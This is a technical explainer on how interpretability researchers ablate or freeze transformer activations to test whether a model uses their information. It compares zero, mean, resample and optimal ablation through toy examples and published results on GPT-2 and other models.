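# Activation freezing and ablation as tests of whether a model uses the information in its internal representations

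## What it means for a model to depend on the information in an activation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations, and the numbers these produce are called activations. Anyone with access to the network's internals can overwrite some activations partway through and let the remaining calculations run. Ablation means overwriting an activation so that it no longer carries its usual information about the input, and freezing means holding one at a fixed value when it would normally vary. Both can be used to test whether the model uses that information. If a language model can no longer do a task after an ablation, this suggests that the task relied on the information in the overwritten activation, while unchanged performance suggests that the task didn't need it.

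Neither conclusion is safe. Replacing an activation removes information, but the rest of the network also has to calculate with the replacement value, and an unusual value can disrupt a calculation that didn't use the information. To tell these two kinds of damage apart, we need some vocabulary, one piece of notation and a stricter definition of information than the everyday one.

### The parts of a transformer

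Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and, in models such as GPT-2, its position in the text. A stack of layers then updates the vector. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights, called its attention pattern, over that position and the earlier ones, and uses the weights to combine information from those positions. An MLP works on each position separately.

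No layer overwrites the vector. Each head and each MLP adds its output to what is already there, and this running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0(x)$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs so far. Because everything goes into one sum, the output of any component can influence any later one, including components many layers further on, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out.

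The equation leaves out normalisation. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. *Weight Patching* (2026) includes this step explicitly. Barez and colleagues omit it for simplicity, because for a fixed input it does little more than multiply the vector by a single number. That is reasonable for describing an undisturbed model, but an intervention can change the number. In a simplified version, the model divides the vector by its length, so the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). If an intervention overwrites the 3 with 0, the new vector (0, 4) has length 4 and becomes (0, 1). A later component that reads only the second entry now receives 1 instead of 0.8, even though the intervention changed only the first entry. In a real model, one component is usually a small part of the sum, so the shift is slight, but it may be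 larger if the component has a very large output.

### Running a model with one value changed

The notation here comes from Li and Janson (2024), *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. $M(x)$ is the output of model $M$ on input $x$, and $A(x)$ is the value that component $A$ takes on that input. The component can be a neuron, a direction in the residual stream, an attention head, a whole layer or the embedding of a token. $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on $x$ with $A$ set to $a$. To compute it, we run the model normally up to $A$, replace $A(x)$ with $a$, and continue the computation with the new value. Setting $A$ to its normal value on $x$ changes nothing, so $M_A(x, A(x)) = M(x)$.

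When the value of $A$ is replaced, the model recomputes everything downstream of $A$ but nothing upstream. The measured effect therefore includes whatever later components do with the new value, even if they never receive a similar value in normal use.

The notation does not specify how to choose $a$. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the average of $A$ over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the value of $A$ on a randomly drawn other input. Li and Janson call a replacement a total ablation if it is statistically independent of the current input, as all three of these are. Adding random noise to $A(x)$ is not a total ablation, because the sum still depends on $x$. A total ablation prevents $A$ from passing on any information about the current input, but the replacement value can still affect the model's later computation.

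### Information as variation

An activation carries information about the input to the extent that it takes different values on different inputs. If a neuron has the value 7 on every input in some set, then knowing its value doesn't help identify which of those inputs the model received. A constant activation carries no information in this sense, even if it is large and the network would perform badly without it.

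The definition requires a reference distribution, which is the set of inputs to vary over. Changing this distribution can change how much information the same activation carries. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this on a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so researchers know exactly how it works. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One attention head uses only the token positions from the input embedding, and these are the same in every text. Resampling, which replaces the embedding with one from another text, therefore preserves the information the head uses, while zeroing the embedding removes it. As a result, the connection from the embedding to the head counts as dispensable under resampling but necessary under zeroing. Miller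 and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task, and that researchers must decide whether working out positions is part of that task.

The same choice of replacement arises in ordinary language. GPT-2 can complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers often study this task by replacing activations with averages over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The next word in each of these sentences should also be a name, so the averages keep the information that a name is due and remove only the information about which name. To also find the part of the model that detects that a name is due, researchers need a different replacement or a wider set of sentences.

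A poorly matched reference set can also hide an effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares mean ablations of blocks in an image classifier with disturbances of equal size that do not target content. On images of 384 pixels a side, the content effect was 0.23 percentage points per block when the means came from images of that size. When the means came from 224-pixel images, the effect was indistinguishable from zero (−0.005 points), because the mismatched means pushed both the ablation and its comparison away from normal values.

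### Content, presence and operating regime

A capability can depend on the information a component carries, on the component's presence, or on the operating conditions the component maintains. Ablating the component can remove any of these.

An activation's content is the part that varies with the input, relative to a stated reference distribution. When people say that a model "uses the information" in an activation, they usually mean that it uses this content.

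Presence means that the component is there with ordinary values, whatever input they came from. An example is the padding token that Li and Janson place at the start of every text. This token is always the same and cannot attend to later tokens, so its activations cannot depend on the text that follows and have no content. Attention heads may still read from it when no other token gives a strong signal, so Li and Janson leave that position alone in their zero and optimal ablations. Overwriting its activations would delete no information about the input but could still change what the heads do.

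The operating regime is the range of values, scales and attention patterns within which the later parts of the network work normally. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes how a direction in activation space can matter only because it keeps the network in this regime. If the activation along some direction is always large and positive and hardly varies, a later component can come to rely on it as a fixed offset. Zeroing that direction would raise the loss sharply and make it seem to carry important information, even though replacing it with a constant nearer to its usual value would hardly raise the loss.

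*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) warned that clamping a direction to a value it rarely takes would probably ruin performance regardless of what the direction encoded. More recently, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a variety of common interventions push activations off their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others trigger behaviour that is dormant in the undisturbed model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that treating an intervention as evidence about how the model naturally works assumes that the model could plausibly be in the altered state.

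The presence of an ordinary value usually keeps the network in its ordinary operating regime, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An average may be a value that the component never actually takes and still cause no problems downstream. A value from another input is ordinary on its own, but it can conflict with the information that other components carry about the current input, and that combination may never have occurred in training.

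### A toy example

Suppose a component writes the activation $a = 10 + s$, where $s$ is +1 for inputs of one class and −1 for inputs of the other, so $a$ is always 11 or 9. The two classes are equally common. Downstream, Task A identifies the class from the sign of $a - 10$ and guesses if $a = 10$. Task B, also downstream, gets its answer from elsewhere in the network and does not use $s$. Both tasks rely on a mechanism that works only when $a$ is between 8 and 12. Outside that range, the output is meaningless and counts as wrong on every input.

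| Replacement | Value written | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 or 9, matching the class | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 10 | 50% | 100% |
| Value from a random other input | 11 or 9, regardless of the class | 50% | 100% |
| Value from the opposite class | 9 in place of 11, 11 in place of 9 | 0% | 100% |

Task B does not depend on the information in the component. The only information in $a$ is $s$, and replacing $a$ with its mean removes $s$ completely but leaves performance at 100%. Task B needs only a value at or near 10. A researcher who tried only zero ablation would see performance fall from 100% to 0% and wrongly conclude that the task depends on the information. Decoding would not have caught the mistake either, because a classifier trained to read $s$ from the activation would succeed every time, whether or not Task B uses $s$. Trained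 networks can behave in a similar way. In *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), removing a set of long-range blocks from a trained network lowered accuracy by 0.3511, compared with 0.0423 for a network that never had them.

Task A does use $s$, but zeroing overstates how much. Without the 8-to-12 restriction, a value of 0 would give $a - 10 = -10$ on every input, so Task A would always name the second class and be right half the time. So of the 100 points of accuracy lost to zeroing, 50 come from losing the information and 50 from setting the activation outside the 8-to-12 range.

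*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures how extreme a replacement is on a scale where the component's own value is +1, the value for the opposite class is −1 and the midpoint is 0. In the toy example, the mean is at 0, and a random other input's value is at +1 or −1 with equal chance. Zero is at −10 for inputs of the first class and +10 for inputs of the second, ten times as far from the midpoint as any value the component produces. Zero is this extreme only because of the offset. If the component wrote $s$ alone, with a working range of −2 to 2, zero would be the mean and would leave Task B untouched. In the image classifiers of the 2018 paper on single directions, ablating to zero even did significantly less damage than ablating to the mean.

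The opposite class's value also takes Task A to 0%, for a different reason. The replacement depends on the current input, so it is not a total ablation, and it still carries the class perfectly, only reversed. Task A reads it correctly and gives the wrong answer every time. This is good evidence that Task A uses $s$, since nothing except $s$ has changed. It is no evidence of what happens when $s$ is missing.

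*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a related pair of methods: "patching moves a contrast, ablation removes a level". Its ablation acts on the model's weights, and its theory covers a single idealised block, but the wording fits the toy example well, with $s$ as the contrast and the 10 as the level.

Suppose a third task, Task C, also takes its answer from elsewhere but works only if $a$ is within half a unit of 9 or 11. Replacing $a$ with its mean, 10, breaks the task. Replacing it with its value from any other input leaves accuracy at 100%, even if that input belongs to a different class. Task C needs the component to be present with an ordinary value, but it works equally well with any such value.

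The result also depends on the reference distribution. If we keep the component and the task the same but restrict the inputs to the first class, $a$ is always 11 and carries no information. Its mean is also 11, so mean ablation changes nothing and leaves Task A at 100%. This result doesn't show that Task A ignores the component, because $a$ never varied across the test inputs.

### Scoring the damage

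Accuracy is the simplest score, but it doesn't distinguish guesses from definite answers. In the table, replacing the activation with either its mean or its value from a random other input leaves accuracy on Task A at 50%. The mean produces a tie, so the answer is a guess, while the other input's value produces a definite answer that is wrong half the time.

Removing information and replacing it with wrong information can have very different effects on the loss. The usual loss for a classifier or a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Li and Janson consider a case with two inputs and two labels. A model that has lost the deciding information and responds sensibly gives each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability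 of 1 and the loss is infinite. Li and Janson call the first kind of harm deletion and the second spoofing. An ablation's overall effect is the loss gap, which is the average loss with the component ablated minus the average loss with it intact.

"Loss" can mean distance from the correct labels or distance from the intact model's outputs. Li and Janson prefer the second. A component may hurt performance on one task while helping on others, so removing it can bring the model closer to the correct labels on that task and make the measured increase in loss negative. When loss is measured against the intact model's outputs, ablation cannot lower it. The drawback is that a component counts as important if it changes the predictions at all, even when it only adds noise that makes them neither better nor worse.

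Language-model studies often use a score based on logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one in the ablated model, as a percentage of the same difference in the intact model. Miller and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. For example, if the intact model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the ablated model's are 2 and 1, averaging first gives 73%, while dividing first gives 525%, because the second prompt alone scores 1,000%. In their tests on GPT-2, some single prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

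For judging lost information, the most useful scores are anchored to chance. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, define retention as

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{loss}_{\text{ablated}}}{\ln k - \text{loss}_{\text{original}}}$$

where $k$ is the number of possible answers and $\ln k$ is the loss from giving each the same probability. Retention is 1 when the ablation does no harm and 0 when the model does no better than chance. With two answers, an original loss of 0.10 and an ablated loss of 0.40, it is 0.293 / 0.593, or about 0.49. The same idea works for accuracy, with $1/k$ in place of $\ln k$ and the signs turned round. On that version Task A in the toy example retains 0 under the mean and −1 under zero.

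Chance is the right floor because losing information cannot by itself take a model below it. Suppose an ablation removes everything the model had to go on in choosing between $k$ equally common answers. Its answers can then no longer follow the truth. If it gives answer $c$ with probability $q_c$ whatever the truth is, its accuracy is the sum of $q_c/k$ over all the answers, which is $1/k$ for any choice of the $q_c$. To do worse, it must either produce something that is not among the answers, as the toy machinery does at 0, or still have information about the truth and get it backwards, as Task A does with the opposite class's value. Accuracy well below chance is therefore a sign that the ablation did something besides deleting information. (If the answers are not equally common, the baseline has to move. With three-quarters of inputs in one class, a model with no information can reach 75%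 by always naming that class.)

When retention is calculated from a loss, misplaced confidence alone can make it negative, because a model that has lost the information but stays confident will do worse than $\ln k$ on average. This probably contributed to Oh and Gobet's results. They fine-tuned language models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments and then removed parts of the prompts. This ablates the input text rather than activations, but retention is calculated the same way. Without the task instructions, average retention was 0.84. When they also replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with placeholders such as "a shape", it fell to −0.12, and with only the history of past choices left it was −0.26. The drop to zero is what one would expect if the models had been using those details. The further drop to −0.26 needs another explanation, since a model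 that spread its probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.

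## Zeros, averages, samples and optimised constants as replacements

An ablation can do more harm than the loss of information accounts for, and how much more depends on the value written in the component's place. In the notation $M_A(x, a)$, that value is $a$. Researchers usually set it in one of five ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero ablation:} \quad & M_A(x,\ 0) \\
\text{mean ablation:} \quad & M_A(x,\ \mathbb{E}[A(X')]) \\
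\text{resample ablation:} \quad & M_A(x,\ A(X')) \\
\text{optimal ablation:} \quad & M_A(x,\ a^*) \\
\text{Gaussian noise:} \quad & M_A(x,\ A(x) + Z)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x$ is the current input, $X'$ is an input drawn at random from the reference distribution, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over that distribution, and $Z$ is random noise with mean zero. The constant $a^*$ is the one that does the least damage:

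$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a),\ M(X))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's.

### What each replacement removes

Zero ablation removes everything the component writes, including any part that is the same on every input. If the component adds its output to the residual stream, writing zero is equivalent to deleting the component. This makes zero ablation a good way to test whether the model would still work if someone removed the component to save memory. It is a weaker test of whether the model uses the component's information, because later components may rely on the constant part.

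Networks trained with dropout are an exception. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, so the network learns to work with zeroed activations, and Li and Janson accept that zero ablation accurately measures lost information in such a network. But dropout also encourages a network to store the same information in several places, which makes each component look less important when it is ablated. Retraining an existing model with dropout also produces a different model from the one under study.

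Mean ablation removes the variation and keeps the average. It also keeps anything that all the inputs in the reference distribution have in common, such as the signal that a name is due in the sentence about John and Mary. It tests whether the model needs the component's value to change from one input to the next. (Researchers can average over examples alone or over token positions as well, which changes what counts as variation.)

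Resample ablation replaces a component's value with one the component produced on another, randomly drawn input. This breaks the link between the value and the current input but keeps the component's whole distribution, so it tests whether it matters which input the value came from. A single draw may be misleading, so researchers average the damage over many draws.

Optimal ablation also replaces the component's output with a constant, $a^*$, which need not be the average. Li and Janson designed it to estimate how well the model could do on a task without the component if the rest of the model stayed the same. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent on batches of examples.

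Gaussian noise blurs the component's value without removing it. Suppose a neuron is +1 for one class of inputs and −1 for the other, and a researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, three times the neuron's own. The sign of the noisy value still matches the class about 63% of the time. If 25 neurons carry the same signal and each receives independent noise, the sign of their average is right about 95% of the time. Large noise on each neuron can therefore leave most of the information intact when a representation is spread over many neurons. Noise does test how sensitive the model is to disturbance. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* used it this way and found that networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster under noise than networks trained on true labels.

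Li and Janson compared noise with an optimised constant in GPT-2 XL, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise of three standard deviations to the embeddings of the subject ("Eiffel Tower") reduced this to 12.3%, and replacing them with the constant reduced it to 8.7%. Some of the difference may come from subject information that the noise didn't remove. The comparison isn't exact, though, because they chose the constant for a later step of the experiment, in which they restored individual components. Another constant might have given a probability above 8.7%.

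### Deletion and spoofing

Besides deleting information, a replacement can insert false or conflicting information. This is called spoofing, and Li and Janson describe two forms of it. The replacement value may lead the model to treat $x$ as a different input $x'$. It may also conflict with the information in the remaining components, so that the model processes $x$ in a way it never processed any training input.

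Suppose the current sentence is about Alice and Bob, and a researcher replaces one attention head's output with that head's output on a sentence about Charlie and David. If later components get the names only from that head, the model may answer "Charlie". If other heads still carry the names Alice and Bob, later components receive a mixture that never occurred in training, so they may not produce a sensible output.

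The second form is probably worse when the two inputs differ in many places. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes sentences like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. All the prompts in this task share one template, so two randomly chosen prompts differ only in the subject and the years. Resampling did relatively more damage on the task with John and Mary, called Indirect Object Identification (IOI), whose prompts come from several templates and may differ at almost every position. This pattern fits the explanation, though the two tasks may also differ in how much they depend on the ablated components.

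Spoofing differs from pushing the model out of distribution. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any change to one neuron creates a combination that the model has never produced. Many such combinations are harmless because later components treat the new value just like the old one. Even an ordinary value can be spoofing if it belongs to a different input.

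### Why no total ablation can beat the best constant

The proof that optimal ablation does the least harm is short. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component always has the value $a$:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a),\ M(X))\right]$$

By definition, $a^*$ is the value at which $g$ is smallest. Any other total ablation draws a replacement $A$ that is independent of the input. Learning that the draw came out as, say, 7 reveals nothing about which input the model received, so the average loss over the runs in which it came out as 7 is just $g(7)$. The loss over all runs is the average of $g$ over the values drawn, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum:

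$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ \geq\ g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The loss gap, $\Delta$, equals the ablated model's loss here because the intact model's distance from its own outputs is zero.

The theorem holds only when the replacement is independent of the input. A replacement that depends on the input can give each input a value that suits it, and so can achieve a lower loss than any constant. The intact model is the extreme case, with a loss gap of zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Gaussian noise or values taken from a chosen, related input.

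Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation each remove all the information a component carries about the current input. If zeroing the component increases the loss more than replacing its output with $a^*$ does, lost information cannot explain the difference. Li and Janson therefore attribute the whole excess, $\Delta - \Delta_{\text{opt}}$, to spoofing.

### A neuron that never takes its average value

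Mean ablation can set a component to a value it never normally takes, despite its reputation as gentler than zero ablation because the mean lies in the middle of the component's range. Suppose a neuron is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classes are equally common. Its mean is then 0. Suppose also that a downstream component determines the class from the neuron's sign, but works only if the neuron's absolute value is at least 0.5. When it works, it assigns a probability of 99% to the class indicated by the sign and 1% to the other. When it fails, it assigns 0.1% to each class and the rest to irrelevant answers. The losses below are negative logarithms of the probability of the correct class.

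| Replacement | Value written | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 or −1, matching the class | 100% | 0.01 |
| Zero or mean | 0 | 0% | 6.91 |
| Resample | +1 or −1 at random | 50% | 2.31 |
| Optimal | always +1 (or always −1) | 50% | 2.31 |

Replacing the neuron's activation with its mean lowers accuracy well below chance. The downstream component does use the neuron's information, but losing that information should only halve accuracy. Using the mean instead of zero doesn't help here because the mean is zero.

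The example also separates two quantities that are easy to confuse, the output at the average activation and the average output over sampled activations:

$$M_A(x,\ \mathbb{E}[A(X')]) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[M_A(x,\ A(X'))]$$

The output at the average activation is the failed one, with a loss of 6.91. The average output is an even mixture of two confident predictions, so it gives each class 50%, for a loss of 0.69, which is exactly the loss from guessing sensibly without the information. Resample ablation, as Li and Janson define it, scores each run separately and then averages the losses. This gives 2.31, because a confident wrong answer raises the loss far more than a confident right answer lowers it. Averaging the outputs before scoring them removes this penalty, but the result describes a pool of runs, since no single run of the network gives each class 50%.

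If everything downstream were linear in $a$, the output at the average value of $a$ would equal the average output. Li and Janson show that the mean would then also be the best constant, provided that damage is measured by squared distance and the linear map doesn't vary with the component's value. Mean ablation is therefore reasonable where the later computation is roughly linear, but it can be arbitrarily bad where it isn't.

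*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plots how often neurons in the attention heads of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, take each value. Most have a single peak around zero, but one has two peaks, neither at zero. The paper proposes replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value, a method it calls peak ablation. For the two-valued neuron above, peak ablation would write +1 or −1, which would do as little harm as any constant can but still be wrong for half of the inputs.

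### How large the difference is in GPT-2

Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, one at a time, and measured the loss gap on the IOI task. They scored each ablated model by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component |
|---|---|---|
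| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

If the excess is all spoofing, then for the median component, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation do not come from lost information.

The averages suggest that the problem is worse for components with large gaps, which are the ones a researcher would pick out first. Across all components, the average optimal gap is only about 9% of the average mean-ablation gap (0.0035 out of 0.0405), compared with 33% for the median component. Components with large gaps count for more in the average, so the optimal gap must be an especially small share of the mean-ablation gap for many of them.

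The choice of replacement also changes how components rank by importance. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of a more careful method, which takes replacement values from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. So zero ablation doesn't just multiply every component's importance by the same factor.

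### How much of the excess is spoofing

The inference from excess harm to spoofing is sound in one direction, because two replacements that carry no information about the input must remove the same amount of that information. A large zero gap alongside a tiny optimal gap is therefore good reason to doubt that the zero gap measures the model's use of information.

For this to work, however, "spoofing" has to include harm that involves no false information about the input, such as harm from a change in the scale of the residual stream or from a missing offset, as with Task B in the earlier toy example. The excess is better understood as all the harm that a better constant would have avoided, whatever the mechanism.

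The loss that remains under the best constant can also include spoofing. Li and Janson concede that if a component normally carries strong, exact information, there may be no value that represents uncertainty, so some spoofing will remain under any constant. In the example of the two-valued neuron, losing the information should produce a loss of 0.69, but the best constant gives 2.31 because every working value strongly indicates one class. Resampling also gives 2.31, so its measured excess over the best constant is zero, even though most of its damage is spoofing. Subtracting the best constant's gap from another method's gap therefore measures only the spoofing that a constant can avoid.

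The search can also fail to find the best constant. In the two-valued example, gradient descent starting from the mean would stay at 0 because small changes there don't affect the loss, and we would wrongly take 6.91 as the optimal loss. Real networks are smoother, but a search that stops early still makes the optimal gap look too large and the excess too small.

A harder problem is that optimisation can make the gap too small. Suppose the network with the two-valued neuron also has a second route to the answer, which switches on only when the neuron exceeds 5. In normal use the neuron never exceeds 1, so the route stays off and the answer depends entirely on the neuron's sign. Replacing the neuron's value with a constant 6 would switch on the route and restore performance. The optimal gap would then be near zero, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the neuron's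 information.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. This argument is only moderately reassuring, because a near-duplicate of a working mechanism may take up little capacity, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found interventions that triggered dormant behaviour.

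The constant is also fitted to the task, so it can overfit the prompts used to find it. Testing on new prompts guards against this, and in the factual-recall experiment Li and Janson fitted their constants on 60% of the data and tested on the other 40%. A constant can still encode something about the task itself, such as a general push towards names in IOI, even if the component never supplied it. Testing on new prompts from the same task doesn't rule this out, because the constant helps on those too. When many components are ablated at once, one component's constant can make up for damage caused by another's.

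The choice of replacement matters most for tests of circuits, which are small parts of a model thought to be enough for a task. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything else. Li and Janson counted 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small and looked for the best circuits for IOI with about 1,000 of them. When they replaced the rest with optimised constants, the loss gap was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. To limit how much could be tuned, they used one constant per component for all token positions and outgoing connections, noting that a separate constant for each connection might let the model compute more. The large improvement despite these restrictions suggests that it doesn't come merely from having many numbers to tune.

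Li and Janson also draw on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the handmade IOI circuit was nearly as good as any of its size, as the best alternative reduced the gap by only 29%. Under the other methods, a search could find circuits with fewer connections and gaps 84–85% lower. Li and Janson trust the handmade circuit because it rests on a detailed understanding of the mechanism, and they conclude that the other methods penalise it unfairly. But the fitted constants may instead be compensating for whatever a circuit lacks, which would make good and mediocre circuits look alike. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether the surviving components still do what they do in the intact model when the fitted constants are used.

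So a small optimal gap shows that the model can reproduce its outputs on these inputs without any information from the component, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model normally uses that information.

Li and Janson also suggest a variant that tests what kind of information a component carries. The researcher fits a small set of constants instead of one, and gives each input whichever constant works best. For the two-valued neuron, the constants +1 and −1 would restore the intact loss of 0.01, which would confirm that the neuron's role is to sort inputs into two groups. The variant is not a total ablation, because the choice of constant depends on the input.

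### When the methods disagree, and when they don't

Zeros do the most damage in GPT-2 and means do less, but this ordering isn't universal. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that zeros did less damage than means in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The experiment ablated increasing numbers of feature maps, which are grids of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. Means did more damage even though each position in the grid had its own average.

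The likely reason is that these networks use ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly 0 when its pattern is absent, so 0 is an ordinary value with a natural meaning. Suppose a neuron is 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest, with a mean of 1. If a later component counts anything above 0.5 as a detection, replacing the neuron's output with 0 gives the wrong result on 10% of images, and replacing it with the mean gives the wrong result on 90%. If the later computation is linear and the measure is squared error, the mean is slightly better, with an average error of 9 against 10. The better constant therefore depends on how later components use the neuron's output as well as on its distribution.

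Pochinkov and colleagues found that, even within a single model, the replacement that best preserves accuracy can depend on how many neurons are ablated. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in four models, in steps of 10%. With half of them ablated, the language model Mistral 7B predicted 51.3% of next tokens correctly when they used each neuron's most common value, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros, compared with about 60% when intact. RoBERTa showed the same order with half of its neurons ablated, but the order reversed at 90%, where accuracy was 11.2% with zeros, 10.5% with means and 6.4% with the most common values. In an image classifier, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

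Resampling was far more damaging in Mistral, leaving accuracy between 18% and 27% at the halfway point. But the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens and text generated by another model, while the test data were ordinary documents. Values drawn from ordinary documents might have done much less harm, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of resample ablation as defined above.

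Miller and colleagues compared means and resampled values more fairly by drawing both from IOI sentences with three unrelated names. They kept the handmade IOI circuit and ablated the rest of GPT-2. The circuit scored lower with resampled values than with means, but the difference was significant only when they ablated whole components, not individual connections. Its score also rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences. A mean over one sentence is a resampled value, and averaging over more sentences dilutes the details of each. A mean over a few examples, such as the roughly seven per template in the original IOI study, may therefore still insert some information about their particular names.

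The choice of replacement sometimes has little effect on the results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablated circuits for six tasks in five language models of up to 4 billion parameters, replacing activations first with zeros and then with their means over altered versions of the task's prompts. It measured how much accuracy each task lost when its own circuit or another task's circuit was ablated. Across 180 such measurements, the drops under zeros and means had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits made of single neurons, depending on how the researchers chose the neurons. The paper's main conclusions held under both methods.

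This is consistent with the GPT-2 results, because a correlation can be high even if one method consistently does more damage, and accuracy is a coarser score than KL divergence. The experiment also chose its circuits by a third method, then ablated the same circuits with zeros and with means, so it doesn't show that searches based on each replacement would find the same circuits.

Even here there were exceptions. The study measured a circuit's importance as the extra accuracy lost by ablating it instead of a random set of the same size, divided by the intact model's accuracy. For one set of neuron circuits, this score was 0.48 with zeros and 0.39 with means in Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.49 and 0.36 in the instruction-tuned version. Differences between tasks were also clearer with means. For neurons chosen by the other method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating another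 task's circuit, by an average of 29.4 percentage points with zeros and 36.1 with means. One would expect this if zeroing adds some damage that affects every task alike.

The disagreement can be starker for a single head. One small experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B tested which attention head drives a particular feature, a direction in the residual stream that becomes active when a word or phrase repeats. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 cut the feature's activation by 57%, far more than zeroing any of the other heads reported. Replacing the same head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% increase from replacing the output of head 2, which had almost no effect when zeroed. A researcher would therefore have named head 3 as the source of the feature if they had used zeros, but would have found no head that drives it if they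 had used means.

The mean result doesn't rule out head 3's involvement, because the experiment calculated the means over the test sequences themselves, which all contained a repetition. If head 3 writes a similar signal whenever something repeats, its mean over those sequences will keep at least part of that signal, and the feature can stay active. Zeroing removes the signal along with everything else the head normally writes. A mean over text without repetitions would better test whether the feature gets the information that a repetition has occurred from head 3.

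## Averaging and freezing across examples, positions and time steps

Researchers can average activations over token positions or time steps as well as over texts. A transformer component has a separate value at each token position, and a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, has one at each time step. Researchers can also freeze the value from one step and use it at all later steps. These replacements remove different information, and some leave the content of the input in place.

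### Splitting an activation into four parts

Let $a_{ip}$ be a component's value on example $i$ at position $p$. We can write it as a sum of four parts:

$$a_{ip} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_p + \gamma_{ip}$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average over all examples and positions. The example effect $\alpha_i$ is the average for example $i$ minus $\mu$, and the position effect $\beta_p$ is the average for position $p$ minus $\mu$. The remainder $\gamma_{ip}$ is what the other three parts don't account for. Two-way analysis of variance uses the same split.

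Suppose the component takes the values (2, 6) at the two positions of one sentence and (4, 12) at the two positions of another.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Sentence 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Average over sentences | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The grand mean is 6, the sentence effects are −2 and +2, and the position effects are −3 and +3. For sentence 1 at position 1, these add up to 6 − 2 − 3 = 1. The actual value is 2, so the remainder is +1. The remainder is −1 at position 2 of sentence 1, and in sentence 2 the remainders are −1 at position 1 and +1 at position 2. The remainders are not zero because the value rises by 4 between the positions in sentence 1 but by 8 in sentence 2.

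| Average taken over | Sentence 1 becomes | Sentence 2 becomes | Parts kept | What a later component can still tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 3, 9 | 3, 9 | $\mu + \beta_p$ | The position |
| Positions | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | $\mu + \alpha_i$ | The sentence |
| Examples and positions | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | $\mu$ | Neither |

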